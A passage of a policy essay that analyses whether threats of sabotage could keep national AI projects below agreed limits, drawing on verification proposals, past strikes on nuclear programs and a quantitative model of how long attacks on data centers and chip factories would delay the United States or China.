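Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but Abecassis considers this reasoning circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, so if it needs inspectors to detect the breach, it can't use that threat to get them admitted.

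He sees one solution, which is to threaten something other than the dangerous project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. They might also let inspectors in and then deceive them.

The problem is less circular than he suggests, because a state doesn't need perfect information to begin. It could use satellites and spies to find the largest data centers, and threaten to attack any whose owner refuses to let inspectors in. A refusal is easy to see, but the state would be threatening to attack a data center without evidence that anyone there had done anything dangerous, and a rival might doubt that it would follow through.

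States could also trade access without threats, each opening its sites in order to see the other's. Any threat could then rest on what the inspectors found. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that states need transparency and verification before they can enforce finer restrictions. On that view, the treaty proposals are right to put verification before enforcement for any limit more precise than "no large clusters".

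### The security window

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe what has to be true for threats of sabotage to keep AI development slow. The key quantity is breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The threat works only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Computer security must therefore fall within a narrow range, keeping out terrorists but not great powers. Disabling a model's data center would do little if thieves were running copies elsewhere. If rival states could not break into the project's systems, they could neither monitor nor disrupt it.

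Even inside this window, a spy who can watch a project can often steal from it, and Arnold warns that observation would gradually become industrial espionage. Theft might calm the weaker state for a while because, as Delaney notes, a country that can keep stealing the leader's models may never fall far enough behind to feel a need for sabotage. But the leader would have good reason to improve its security and close the window.

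Barnett and Scher suggest ways to depend less on weak security. States could agree on monitoring, track the location of AI chips, and ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling some data centers and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap ships.

These measures work best before AI can do most AI research. The laboratory at 95 percent already has models that could continue the work, so its breakout time might be short even with few chips. Barnett and Scher think states might then have to delete such models, and that the deletion would be difficult to verify. The models are files, and one hidden copy would be enough to continue the work.

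### What verification could provide

Technical proposals have become more detailed since 2025, and some don't depend on finding large clusters. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners should remain useful even if developers split training among fairly small sites. Checks on AI chips would fail if developers could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Whistleblowers might still report such training, but automation reduces the number of people who could. A laboratory at 95 percent automation could operate with few researchers and choose them for their loyalty.

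Chinese researchers are also interested in verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two countries could verify and what their past cooperation suggests.

Daley is less worried about the technology than about how governments would use it. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three. Each side based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

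Inspectors who check whether a training run is legal under an AI agreement may also learn how fast a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organizes its research. Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and have one purpose. Fermenters are harder because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centers somewhere between the two.

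Better monitoring technology may not help, because AI that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. A government that fears this will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then point to every conceivable way of cheating and demand more inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

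Daley proposes an agreement under which states would declare and monitor large training runs but would not have to stop them. Even this modest agreement assumes that both sides prefer warning to surprise, and a leader who expected a permanent advantage from superintelligence would not. That leader would also be the most likely target of a sabotage threat, so verification by consent may be unavailable where deterrence most depends on it.

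Where both sides do want warning, Daley wants equipment to report on training as it happens, since no one can prevent a violation discovered after the model has been trained and copied. He also wants experts to test such systems together, including how much secret information they leak, before governments settle their positions. Seismologists did something similar for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. The laboratory in the example would go from 60 percent automation to superintelligence in only two years, so the tests would have to begin well before it reached 60 percent.

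## What past attacks on nuclear programs achieved

No state is known to have attacked an AI project to keep it below a ceiling, but several have attacked nuclear programs to keep a rival from getting the bomb. These attacks are the closest precedent for using force to stop an AI project.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope U-235, and a weapon needs roughly 90 percent. Enrichment plants usually raise the U-235 share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. An attacker can target the reactor, the centrifuges, the finished material or the scientists.

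### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, Osirak, and Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase a step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried diplomacy first. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up the reactor cores in France shortly before shipment. According to John Correll, this set the project back six months. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. The UN Security Council condemned the raid.

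How much time the raid gained depends on what the reactor could have produced. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collected estimates of its plutonium output. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so the estimates imply very different dates:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
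| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more skeptical and thought that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. To take the plutonium unnoticed, Iraq would also have had to make about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in a building where French technicians worked every day. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it found out. Reiter concludes that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb and that destroying it gained little.

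In response to the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraqi engineers how to hide heat sources from satellites and how to design walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

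*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. Before the raid on Osirak, the Iraqi effort had little political direction and no facilities outside the view of inspectors. The raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and ten years later Iraq was close to having a bomb. But the raid also forced the Iraqis to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, which was harder and took longer. Reiter disagreed that the weapons program began only after the raid, since Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. The two accounts could both be right, because Saddam could have given that order long before anyone organized the work.

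### The argument that the raid bought decisive time

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, made a more careful argument that requires a much shorter delay. He argued that the raid only had to keep Iraq from having a bomb when the Gulf War broke out in 1991, because the inspections and sanctions that followed ended the program for good. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, personally thanked the Israeli pilots.

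Jeremy Tamsett made this argument in the most detail. He argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch to uranium enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems it could not overcome, and that it still had no bomb in 1991.

Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. Iraqi scientists in 1991 also still didn't know how to build the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. These problems would have delayed a plutonium bomb as much as a uranium one. Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. So Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 with or without the raid, and might well have had one a few years later if it had not invaded Kuwait.

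Saddam's invasion of Kuwait was a blunder that no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981. The American bombing that followed in 1991 still missed parts of Iraq's enrichment program because the planners didn't know about them. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that only inspectors with authority to dismantle the program removed the danger.

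In a later op-ed, Braut-Hegghammer responded to the claim that strikes delay a nuclear program by asking what the attacker would do with the delay. The attacker can strike again, contain the country or overthrow its government, and she argues that all three went badly in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Ramberg's point about the inspectors suggests that containment worked better than she allows. Her question is still a good one, because a delay has little value to an attacker with no plan for using it.

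### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet operating. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep international inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned the strike.

Israel's bombing of Syria's reactor is the clearest success on record. Syria had only one reactor and had relied on foreigners to build it. Ramberg takes the case to show that force can end a nuclear program if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought the mission would be easy but still declined, because he feared the reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning.

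### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site. The attack harmed nobody and did not start a war, but MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Ramberg, writing in 2012, thought that cyberattacks on the centrifuges had set Iran back only months. By then, Iran had already made significant quantities of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

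Ramberg contrasts this with the sabotage of the Osirak cores in 1979, which he thinks would have delayed the reactor by years if it had fully succeeded. Iraq was waiting for one large object it could not make itself, while Iran had thousands of similar machines and knew how to build more.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared sites until the bombing, said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program. But it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium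 enrichment programme*).

President Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early assessment by US intelligence put the setback at a few months, which the White House called "flat-out wrong" (NPR, *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*, 2025). US intelligence agencies later settled on a longer delay. Sources told Reuters that the agencies believed before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward that it would need nine months to a year (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). By these estimates, the campaign added six months, give or take three.

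A second, much longer war began on February 28, 2026. As of early May, the agencies had not changed their estimate. The United States had mostly attacked conventional forces, and few large nuclear targets remained that it could easily destroy. Israel did hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing facility in March.

The attacks left Iran with its highly enriched uranium, the part of its program that was easiest to move and hide. The IAEA thinks this uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said almost half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably still in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, the only target that did not appear to have suffered serious damage in 2025 (Crellin 2026). Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the program, said American bombs probably could not reach the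 uranium there. US officials considered sending soldiers into the tunnels to take it.

By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to account for Iran's uranium for a year and a half, four Western governments complained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). It also did not know the location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In November 2026, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the program (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program*, 2026).

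Since the 2025 bombing, the IAEA has inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss more inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also worries that information given to inspectors could leak. That concern may be an excuse, but it would be hard to dismiss, since inspectors' reports do help an attacker choose targets.

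The real delay could be longer than the official estimate. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that Iran has lost the air defenses it would need to protect a rush to build a bomb. Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, though Ramberg had seen no material effect from earlier assassinations in Iraq or Iran. The former inspector David Albright says that bombing destroys practical know-how, though knowledge survives, so Iran might now build a weapon that fails.

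In the second war, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. This set off a global energy crisis that hurt the attackers and everyone else. A truce in April did not last, and the war was still going on in early December, when CBS News published *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### China in the 1960s

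In the early 1960s some American officials feared that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. Fuhrmann describes two of the options: attacking the Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons, or using saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy the main plants. The deliberations continued into 1964, but the government held back, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested its first bomb that year.

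The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage, and China could not have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, but the prospect of a large conventional war was apparently enough to deter Washington. Five years later, when China had the bomb, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis but also held back.

Several other governments came close to attacking a nuclear program. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war over North Korea's reactors, but the two countries reached an agreement instead. That case partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect the threat of force to push states into negotiations. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

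### Statistical evidence

It is hard to tell from a single case what would have happened without an attack, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) looked for patterns across many. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, they compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

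In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for a history of violent conflict between the two states, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate that large relative to its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later got the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other technologies.

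The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with the American decision on China. This may be because the data include strikes that governments only considered. A badly frightened president may ask for attack plans regardless of the likely consequences, then reject the plans because of them. If so, the study is better evidence that governments will consider attacking AI projects than that they will attack them.

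In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 to see whether such attacks work. Peacetime strikes only modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime strikes were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. During the Second World War, for example, British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. A year later, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months.

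They also found that strikes worked best when the attacker acted well before the threat was imminent, which is when a strike is hardest to justify under international law. The AI limits that are easiest to monitor raise the same problem.

Sixteen is a small sample, and nearly all the attacks Fuhrmann lists hit the German, Iraqi, Iranian or Syrian program. Attackers also choose their targets. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had a single main chokepoint, so Israel had to destroy only one building in each case. The average result is therefore probably better than an attacker could expect against a larger program. Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that many of the conditions behind past successes were missing in Iran, and the results since 2025 fit that warning.

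### Lessons for AI

Like the Osirak reactor, a frontier data center is a conspicuous target full of equipment that few suppliers can replace. France did not rebuild Osirak after the 1981 attack, and Iraq had to find another route to a bomb. A country that buys its AI chips abroad could face the same problem if the sellers refused to replace the chips it lost. The United States and China have many data centers and thousands of capable engineers, so they look much more like Iran, or like an even harder target.

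Model weights are roughly comparable to Iran's uranium. Both are compact products of a long industrial process and can survive the destruction of the facility that made them. Weights are harder for an attacker to eliminate, because a developer can copy them freely, while soldiers could in principle carry off all of Iran's uranium. But weights are of little use without chips to run them, just as Iran's uranium needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. Research methods would also survive, in people's heads and in published papers.

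The history of inspections in Iraq and Iran gives reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would open data centers to inspectors. Both countries had IAEA inspectors before they were bombed. Iraq then moved its weapons work out of their sight, and Iran shut them out of the damaged sites. Iraq eventually let inspectors dismantle its program, but only after a crushing defeat, which nobody can plan to impose on China or the United States. Iran now gives continuing threats as its reason for keeping inspectors out, which weakens the possible reply from Hendrycks and Khoja that MAIM is supposed to work by threat, not actual attack.

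States also learn from other countries' experience. Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all tried to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities after the attack on Osirak. The first state to bomb an AI data center might find it an easy target, but every developer would then have a reason to build its next one underground or split it into smaller sites.

In several of these attacks, the attacker risked little because the target had few ways to retaliate. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and when Libya later proposed a revenge raid on Israel's Dimona reactor, Saddam's government showed little interest. Iran could retaliate far more forcefully, even without nuclear weapons.

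No state has carried out a serious attack on the main nuclear program of an established nuclear power. Some American officials called for one against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered one against China in 1969. The closest case was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the main site of Israel's undeclared nuclear program, but did not come close to hitting it.

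## How long an attack would delay an AI project

The delay caused by an attack on a nuclear program depended mostly on how hard it was to replace what the attacker destroyed. The same should be true for AI. A project needs training runs, power and cooling, data centers full of chips, and factories that make more chips. Its developers might restart a training run within days, but losing a few chip factories could limit the supply of chips for years.

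### Training runs

Sabotaging a training run need not hurt anyone, and the victim may not notice for a while, but the damage is the easiest to undo. Abecassis argues in his MIRI essay that developers track a model's performance so closely during pretraining that they would probably notice interference long before the run ended. They can then resume training from the last good copy of the weights.

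time lost = training since the last clean copy + time to find and fix the fault

Suppose saboteurs corrupt a 90-day training run on day 30. Engineers who notice the next day lose little more than the time the repair takes. If they notice on day 80, they have to repeat 50 days of training. Subtle sabotage can therefore delay a project longer than a crash, but it also does less harm to the model, and a developer in a hurry may accept a slightly worse model rather than repeat the training.

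Malware could also destroy the chips themselves, as Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges. Abecassis doubts that it would reach most of them, because a developer's chips may be of different makes and at sites run by different companies. Operators who saw the damage spreading could also turn off the power. A developer that trains on one type of chip in one place would be much less protected.

Repeated cyberattacks also become less effective, because each one exposes a weakness that the victim can repair. After a few serious incidents, a company might disconnect its most sensitive clusters from outside networks, split its researchers into separate teams and screen them properly. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. Barnett and Scher treat the effectiveness of every kind of sabotage as an open research question, and suspect that much of the relevant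 information is classified.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act out an AI race. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and it is also weak evidence about real data centers because the people running an exercise decide how much damage an attack does.

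### Power, cooling and buildings

A data center that loses power or cooling has to stop, but most of its chips should survive and can resume work when both are restored. According to Brookings, disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. How long it stays offline depends on spare parts. A developer with replacements in storage might need days to recover, but one that has to order heavy electrical equipment must wait in a queue with everyone else building data centers.

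Destroying the building and its chips does more lasting damage. The developer needs new hardware and perhaps a new site with its own power supply, which can take years to arrange in some parts of the United States. Rebuilding on the same site should be quicker if the grid connection survives.

The attacker also has to choose the right data center. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. Striking that data center would harm the attacker politically as much as striking the real project, but would delay the project very little.

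### The Iranian strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the second Iran war began, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. The Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

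The drones hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates directly. In Bahrain, a drone came down close enough to damage a third. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of facilities that let customers keep working if one group fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain was disrupted, and the whole region went offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The damage in Bahrain exceeded what the region's backup arrangements could withstand, and on September 15 the company said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones.

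More than six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and working on the other two zones there. It promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that AWS gave no timeline for recovery.

Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings. They restored backups or copied data they could still reach, and moved their work to other regions (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon as a whole hardly slowed down. It had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure.

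These strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centers are vulnerable. A few drones, much cheaper than the equipment they hit, put facilities out of action for at least half a year. But the strikes also support Abecassis, because an organization that kept copies elsewhere could carry on.

An AI developer would be somewhere between Amazon and Amazon's customers. It could copy its weights and code to another continent as easily as a bank copies its accounts, but it would have more trouble finding another 100,000 chips. Haranas quotes an executive at an AWS partner saying that computing capacity is already scarce. A government could take chips from other users, though, which could greatly shorten the delay.

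Iran also had an easier task than a state attacking the American or Chinese mainland would have, because its targets were just across the Gulf, in small countries already under attack. Nobody has tested whether drones or missiles could reach dozens of sites deep inside a large nuclear power.

### Underground data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centers run too hot to bury easily, and simple physics supports this. A large AI data center can draw a gigawatt or more, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing one gigawatt by evaporation takes more than 400 liters of water per second. A bunker could protect the chips, but the cooling equipment and power lines would still have to reach the surface, where an attacker could hit them. The uranium Iran stored in tunnels at Isfahan was much easier to protect because stored uranium needs no power line and gives off very little heat.

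Brookings lists underground construction, reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses among the available protections. It warns that they are costly and may still fail against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply. A developer could build its own power plant on the site, as some already do to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but it would have to defend the plant too.

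Burying a data center would still limit the damage an attacker could do. If missiles can reach only the transformers and cooling towers, the chips survive, and the developer may resume work once it replaces the surface equipment. The Emirates began considering underground data centers after the strikes, so at least one government thinks they may be worth the cost. But a country in a race may finish digging too late if it starts only when it fears an attack.

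### Chip factories

Chip factories take the longest to replace. A handful of plants, mostly in Taiwan, make and package the most advanced chips. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of the new compute expected over the following years, even if the companies that make memory and chipmaking equipment were untouched.

Stopping the supply of new chips would not affect those already in data centers, so the effect depends on how much of the compute a project needs has yet to arrive. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to double its total every year, adding 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. If an attacker destroys 90 of its existing units but the new chips arrive on schedule, the country has 110 units after a year, more than before the attack, and 310 after two years instead of 400. If the attacker stops the new chips instead, the country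 keeps its 100 units but never gets the other 300.

An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also harm every other country that buys from them, including the attacker. China's AI companies depend on chips made there, some imported legally and some smuggled. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Beijing could look for ways to slow American AI if its leaders believed a breakthrough was near, and it has already begun to put pressure on sensitive American supply chains. Rare earths give China less leverage than chips give the United States, because the United States could get more rare earths from Australia and Canada or mine more at home.

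### Doing more with fewer chips

Bombs do not destroy better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a developer loses 90 percent of its compute, its algorithms have to become ten times as efficient to restore its effective compute. At six times a year, that takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

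or about 15 months. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, which gives 25 months, though they warn that progress is sometimes much faster than the historical average. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, which fits the 15-month figure well.

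But 15 months is the time a developer needs to get back to where it was, and it would have been moving forward in the meantime. It may also receive new chips. To see how much this matters, suppose again that compute would have doubled every year. Without an attack, effective compute would then have grown twelvefold a year. These are the delays in reaching a given level of effective compute, if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year throughout:

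| Attack | Level one year away | Level three years away |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of existing chips, but new ones arrive on schedule | 2.4 months | 17 days |
| Stops all new chips, but leaves existing ones | 5 months | 14 months |
| Does both | 20 months | 29 months |

In the last row, for example, a developer one year from its goal needs twelve times its original effective compute but has only a tenth of its chips left. Its algorithms have to improve 120-fold, which takes 2.7 years instead of one. Destroying the existing chips causes little delay by itself, because new chips soon outnumber the ones destroyed.

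The calculation also assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same pace with far fewer chips. They probably would not, because they test new ideas by training models. If losing the chips halved the rate of progress, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year (the square root of six), and making up for the loss would take 31 months rather than 15.

Kaplan's December 2026 account gives reasons to think that better algorithms could compensate for lost chips, but also that the loss would set a project back. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. An attacker who relied on such estimates would overestimate how many chips a rival needs to train a frontier model, and so how many it could safely leave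 intact. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. Destroying 900,000 of a company's million chips would therefore not stop it from training such a model. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the final training run uses only part of the compute that research needs.

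Progress could be much faster if AI takes over the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after a company fully automates AI research and goes as fast as it can. At that rate, a tenfold loss would take two months to make up. But automated researchers run on chips, so an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the chips would also remove most of the researchers. This would slow the research by an amount that nobody can yet estimate well.

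### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A quantitative model from 2026 combines these effects to estimate how long physical attacks on chips and chip factories would keep the United States or China from superintelligence. Abecassis and Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, both gave feedback on the work.

The model starts with the effective compute that a milestone requires, using the AI Futures Project's benchmarks for a superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence. It takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and uses Epoch AI's data on large clusters to help divide that compute between the countries and among their data centers. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress estimates how quickly algorithms improve with a given amount of compute, so losing chips also slows research. The author runs the forecast with and without an attack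 and compares the dates on which the country reaches the milestone.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | The leading chip and packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both at once | Little increase in the peak delay, but late attacks work better |
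| Maximal | Both, then 90% of the new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

The growth of compute explains the result in the first row. Each year brings more new compute than the last, which soon makes up for even a 90 percent loss, as in the simpler calculation above.

Attacks on the supply chain work best while AI is immature and most of the chips a project will need have not been made. Their value levels off around the time powerful models appear, because most of the necessary chips are in place by then. That is also when a government would have the evidence to justify an attack. To cause a delay at that stage, an attacker has to hit data centers, as in the medium scenario, where the attacker also keeps replacements from arriving.

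The maximal scenario succeeds because the ruined factories produce few chips and the attacker destroys most of those once they are installed. Compute has diminishing returns in research, so the last few percent the defender has left are the most valuable to it and the most useful for an attacker to destroy. But the attacker has to keep finding and bombing new data centers for years, instead of carrying out a single raid.

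In these scenarios, an attack during the final year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. The author suggests assuming that physical attacks on compute would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and concludes that a state determined to continue would eventually succeed. That is well short of the indefinite standoff some readers expect from MAIM, but it is compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's hope of delaying superintelligence for "some years". These estimates don't establish whether a delay of this length would deter anyone.

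Even this much delay would take a very large attack. Most of a country's compute is in perhaps a few dozen places, and the author conservatively expects several dozen targets once the supply chain is included. Each target may contain several halls, factory buildings or grid connections that an attacker has to destroy separately. Iran damaged three buildings in the Gulf. Delaying the American or Chinese program by several years would require more than ten times as many successful attacks, against a far better defended country.

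### Pooling the surviving chips

A government could respond to an attack by reassigning its remaining chips to AI research. Most of a country's compute serves cloud customers, other companies and ordinary users of AI. In the model, the government can give 90 percent of both surviving and new compute to the leading AI company, which spends all of it on research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack.

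For example, suppose the leading company has 20 of a country's 100 units of compute and uses 37 percent of them to serve customers, the model's starting share. That leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack destroys 90 percent of all compute, and the government gives the company nine of the ten remaining units. The company stops serving customers and uses all nine for research, only 29 percent less than before the attack. Without pooling, and with the same share still serving customers, it would have had 1.3 units for research.

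An attack that hits only the factories could speed a project up, at least for a while. All 100 existing units would survive, and the company could go from 12.6 units of research compute to 90, seven times as much. The author's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into nationalizing compute, which leaves the leading American laboratory with more than it would otherwise have had.

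This is probably the model's most important result, though the assumption of 90 percent pooling favors the defender. The surviving chips would be of different types and ages. They would also tend to be in smaller clusters, since the attacker would have hit the largest first, and a single training run is harder to do across scattered sites than at one large site. Taking nearly all the compute away from hospitals, banks and other users would do enormous damage to the economy. A government might accept that damage after an attack on its territory, but it would have to keep accepting it for years.

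Pooling also gives an attacker a new reason to strike data centers as well as factories, since the leading project could use any large cluster left standing. A thorough attacker would have to treat a cloud provider's ordinary servers as military targets if they contained suitable chips.

### China's weaker position

The two countries would get different results from such an attack. The author estimates that China has about 14 percent of the world's compute, and assumes that its share will fall to 9 percent by the date of the strike as the United States resticts imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad. Astral Codex Ten likewise estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

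China would therefore have to destroy many more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are much less able to operate far from home. If it also attacked the factories in Taiwan, it would cut off a major source of its own chips. The United States could then retaliate against a smaller number of Chinese data centers and leave China further behind than before. The author considers a first strike by China almost infeasible and an American one very difficult.

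This fits poorly with MAIM, in which each side is supposed to be able to disable the other's project. China is currently the country most likely to fall behind, and it is also less able to slow its rival by force. It would have to rely on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as hackers and insiders, which the model does not cover.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

The model assumes that the defender keeps building data centers on the original schedule despite the attack, whatever the cost. Private investors and insurers would be much more cautious about billion-dollar buildings once a foreign power had started bombing them. A government could replace their money, but if it hesitated, the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

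Other assumptions make the delay look longer than it might be. The author assumes that an attack destroys a set share of compute and doesn't estimate the chance that the missiles get through. An attacker who planned to destroy 90 percent of the compute might destroy only half. The author also assumes that developers keep concentrating their chips in a few huge sites, but a country that expected an attack could start spreading them out beforehand.

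The model covers only attacks on compute. Power stations could be easier to reach than the data centers they supply, and losing a few hundred leading researchers might slow a project in ways that can't be measured by counting chips. The model also doesn't estimate the effect of cyberattacks. The author thinks threats of less severe attacks might still work, but wants more research on them because nobody knows how much delay such attacks would cause.

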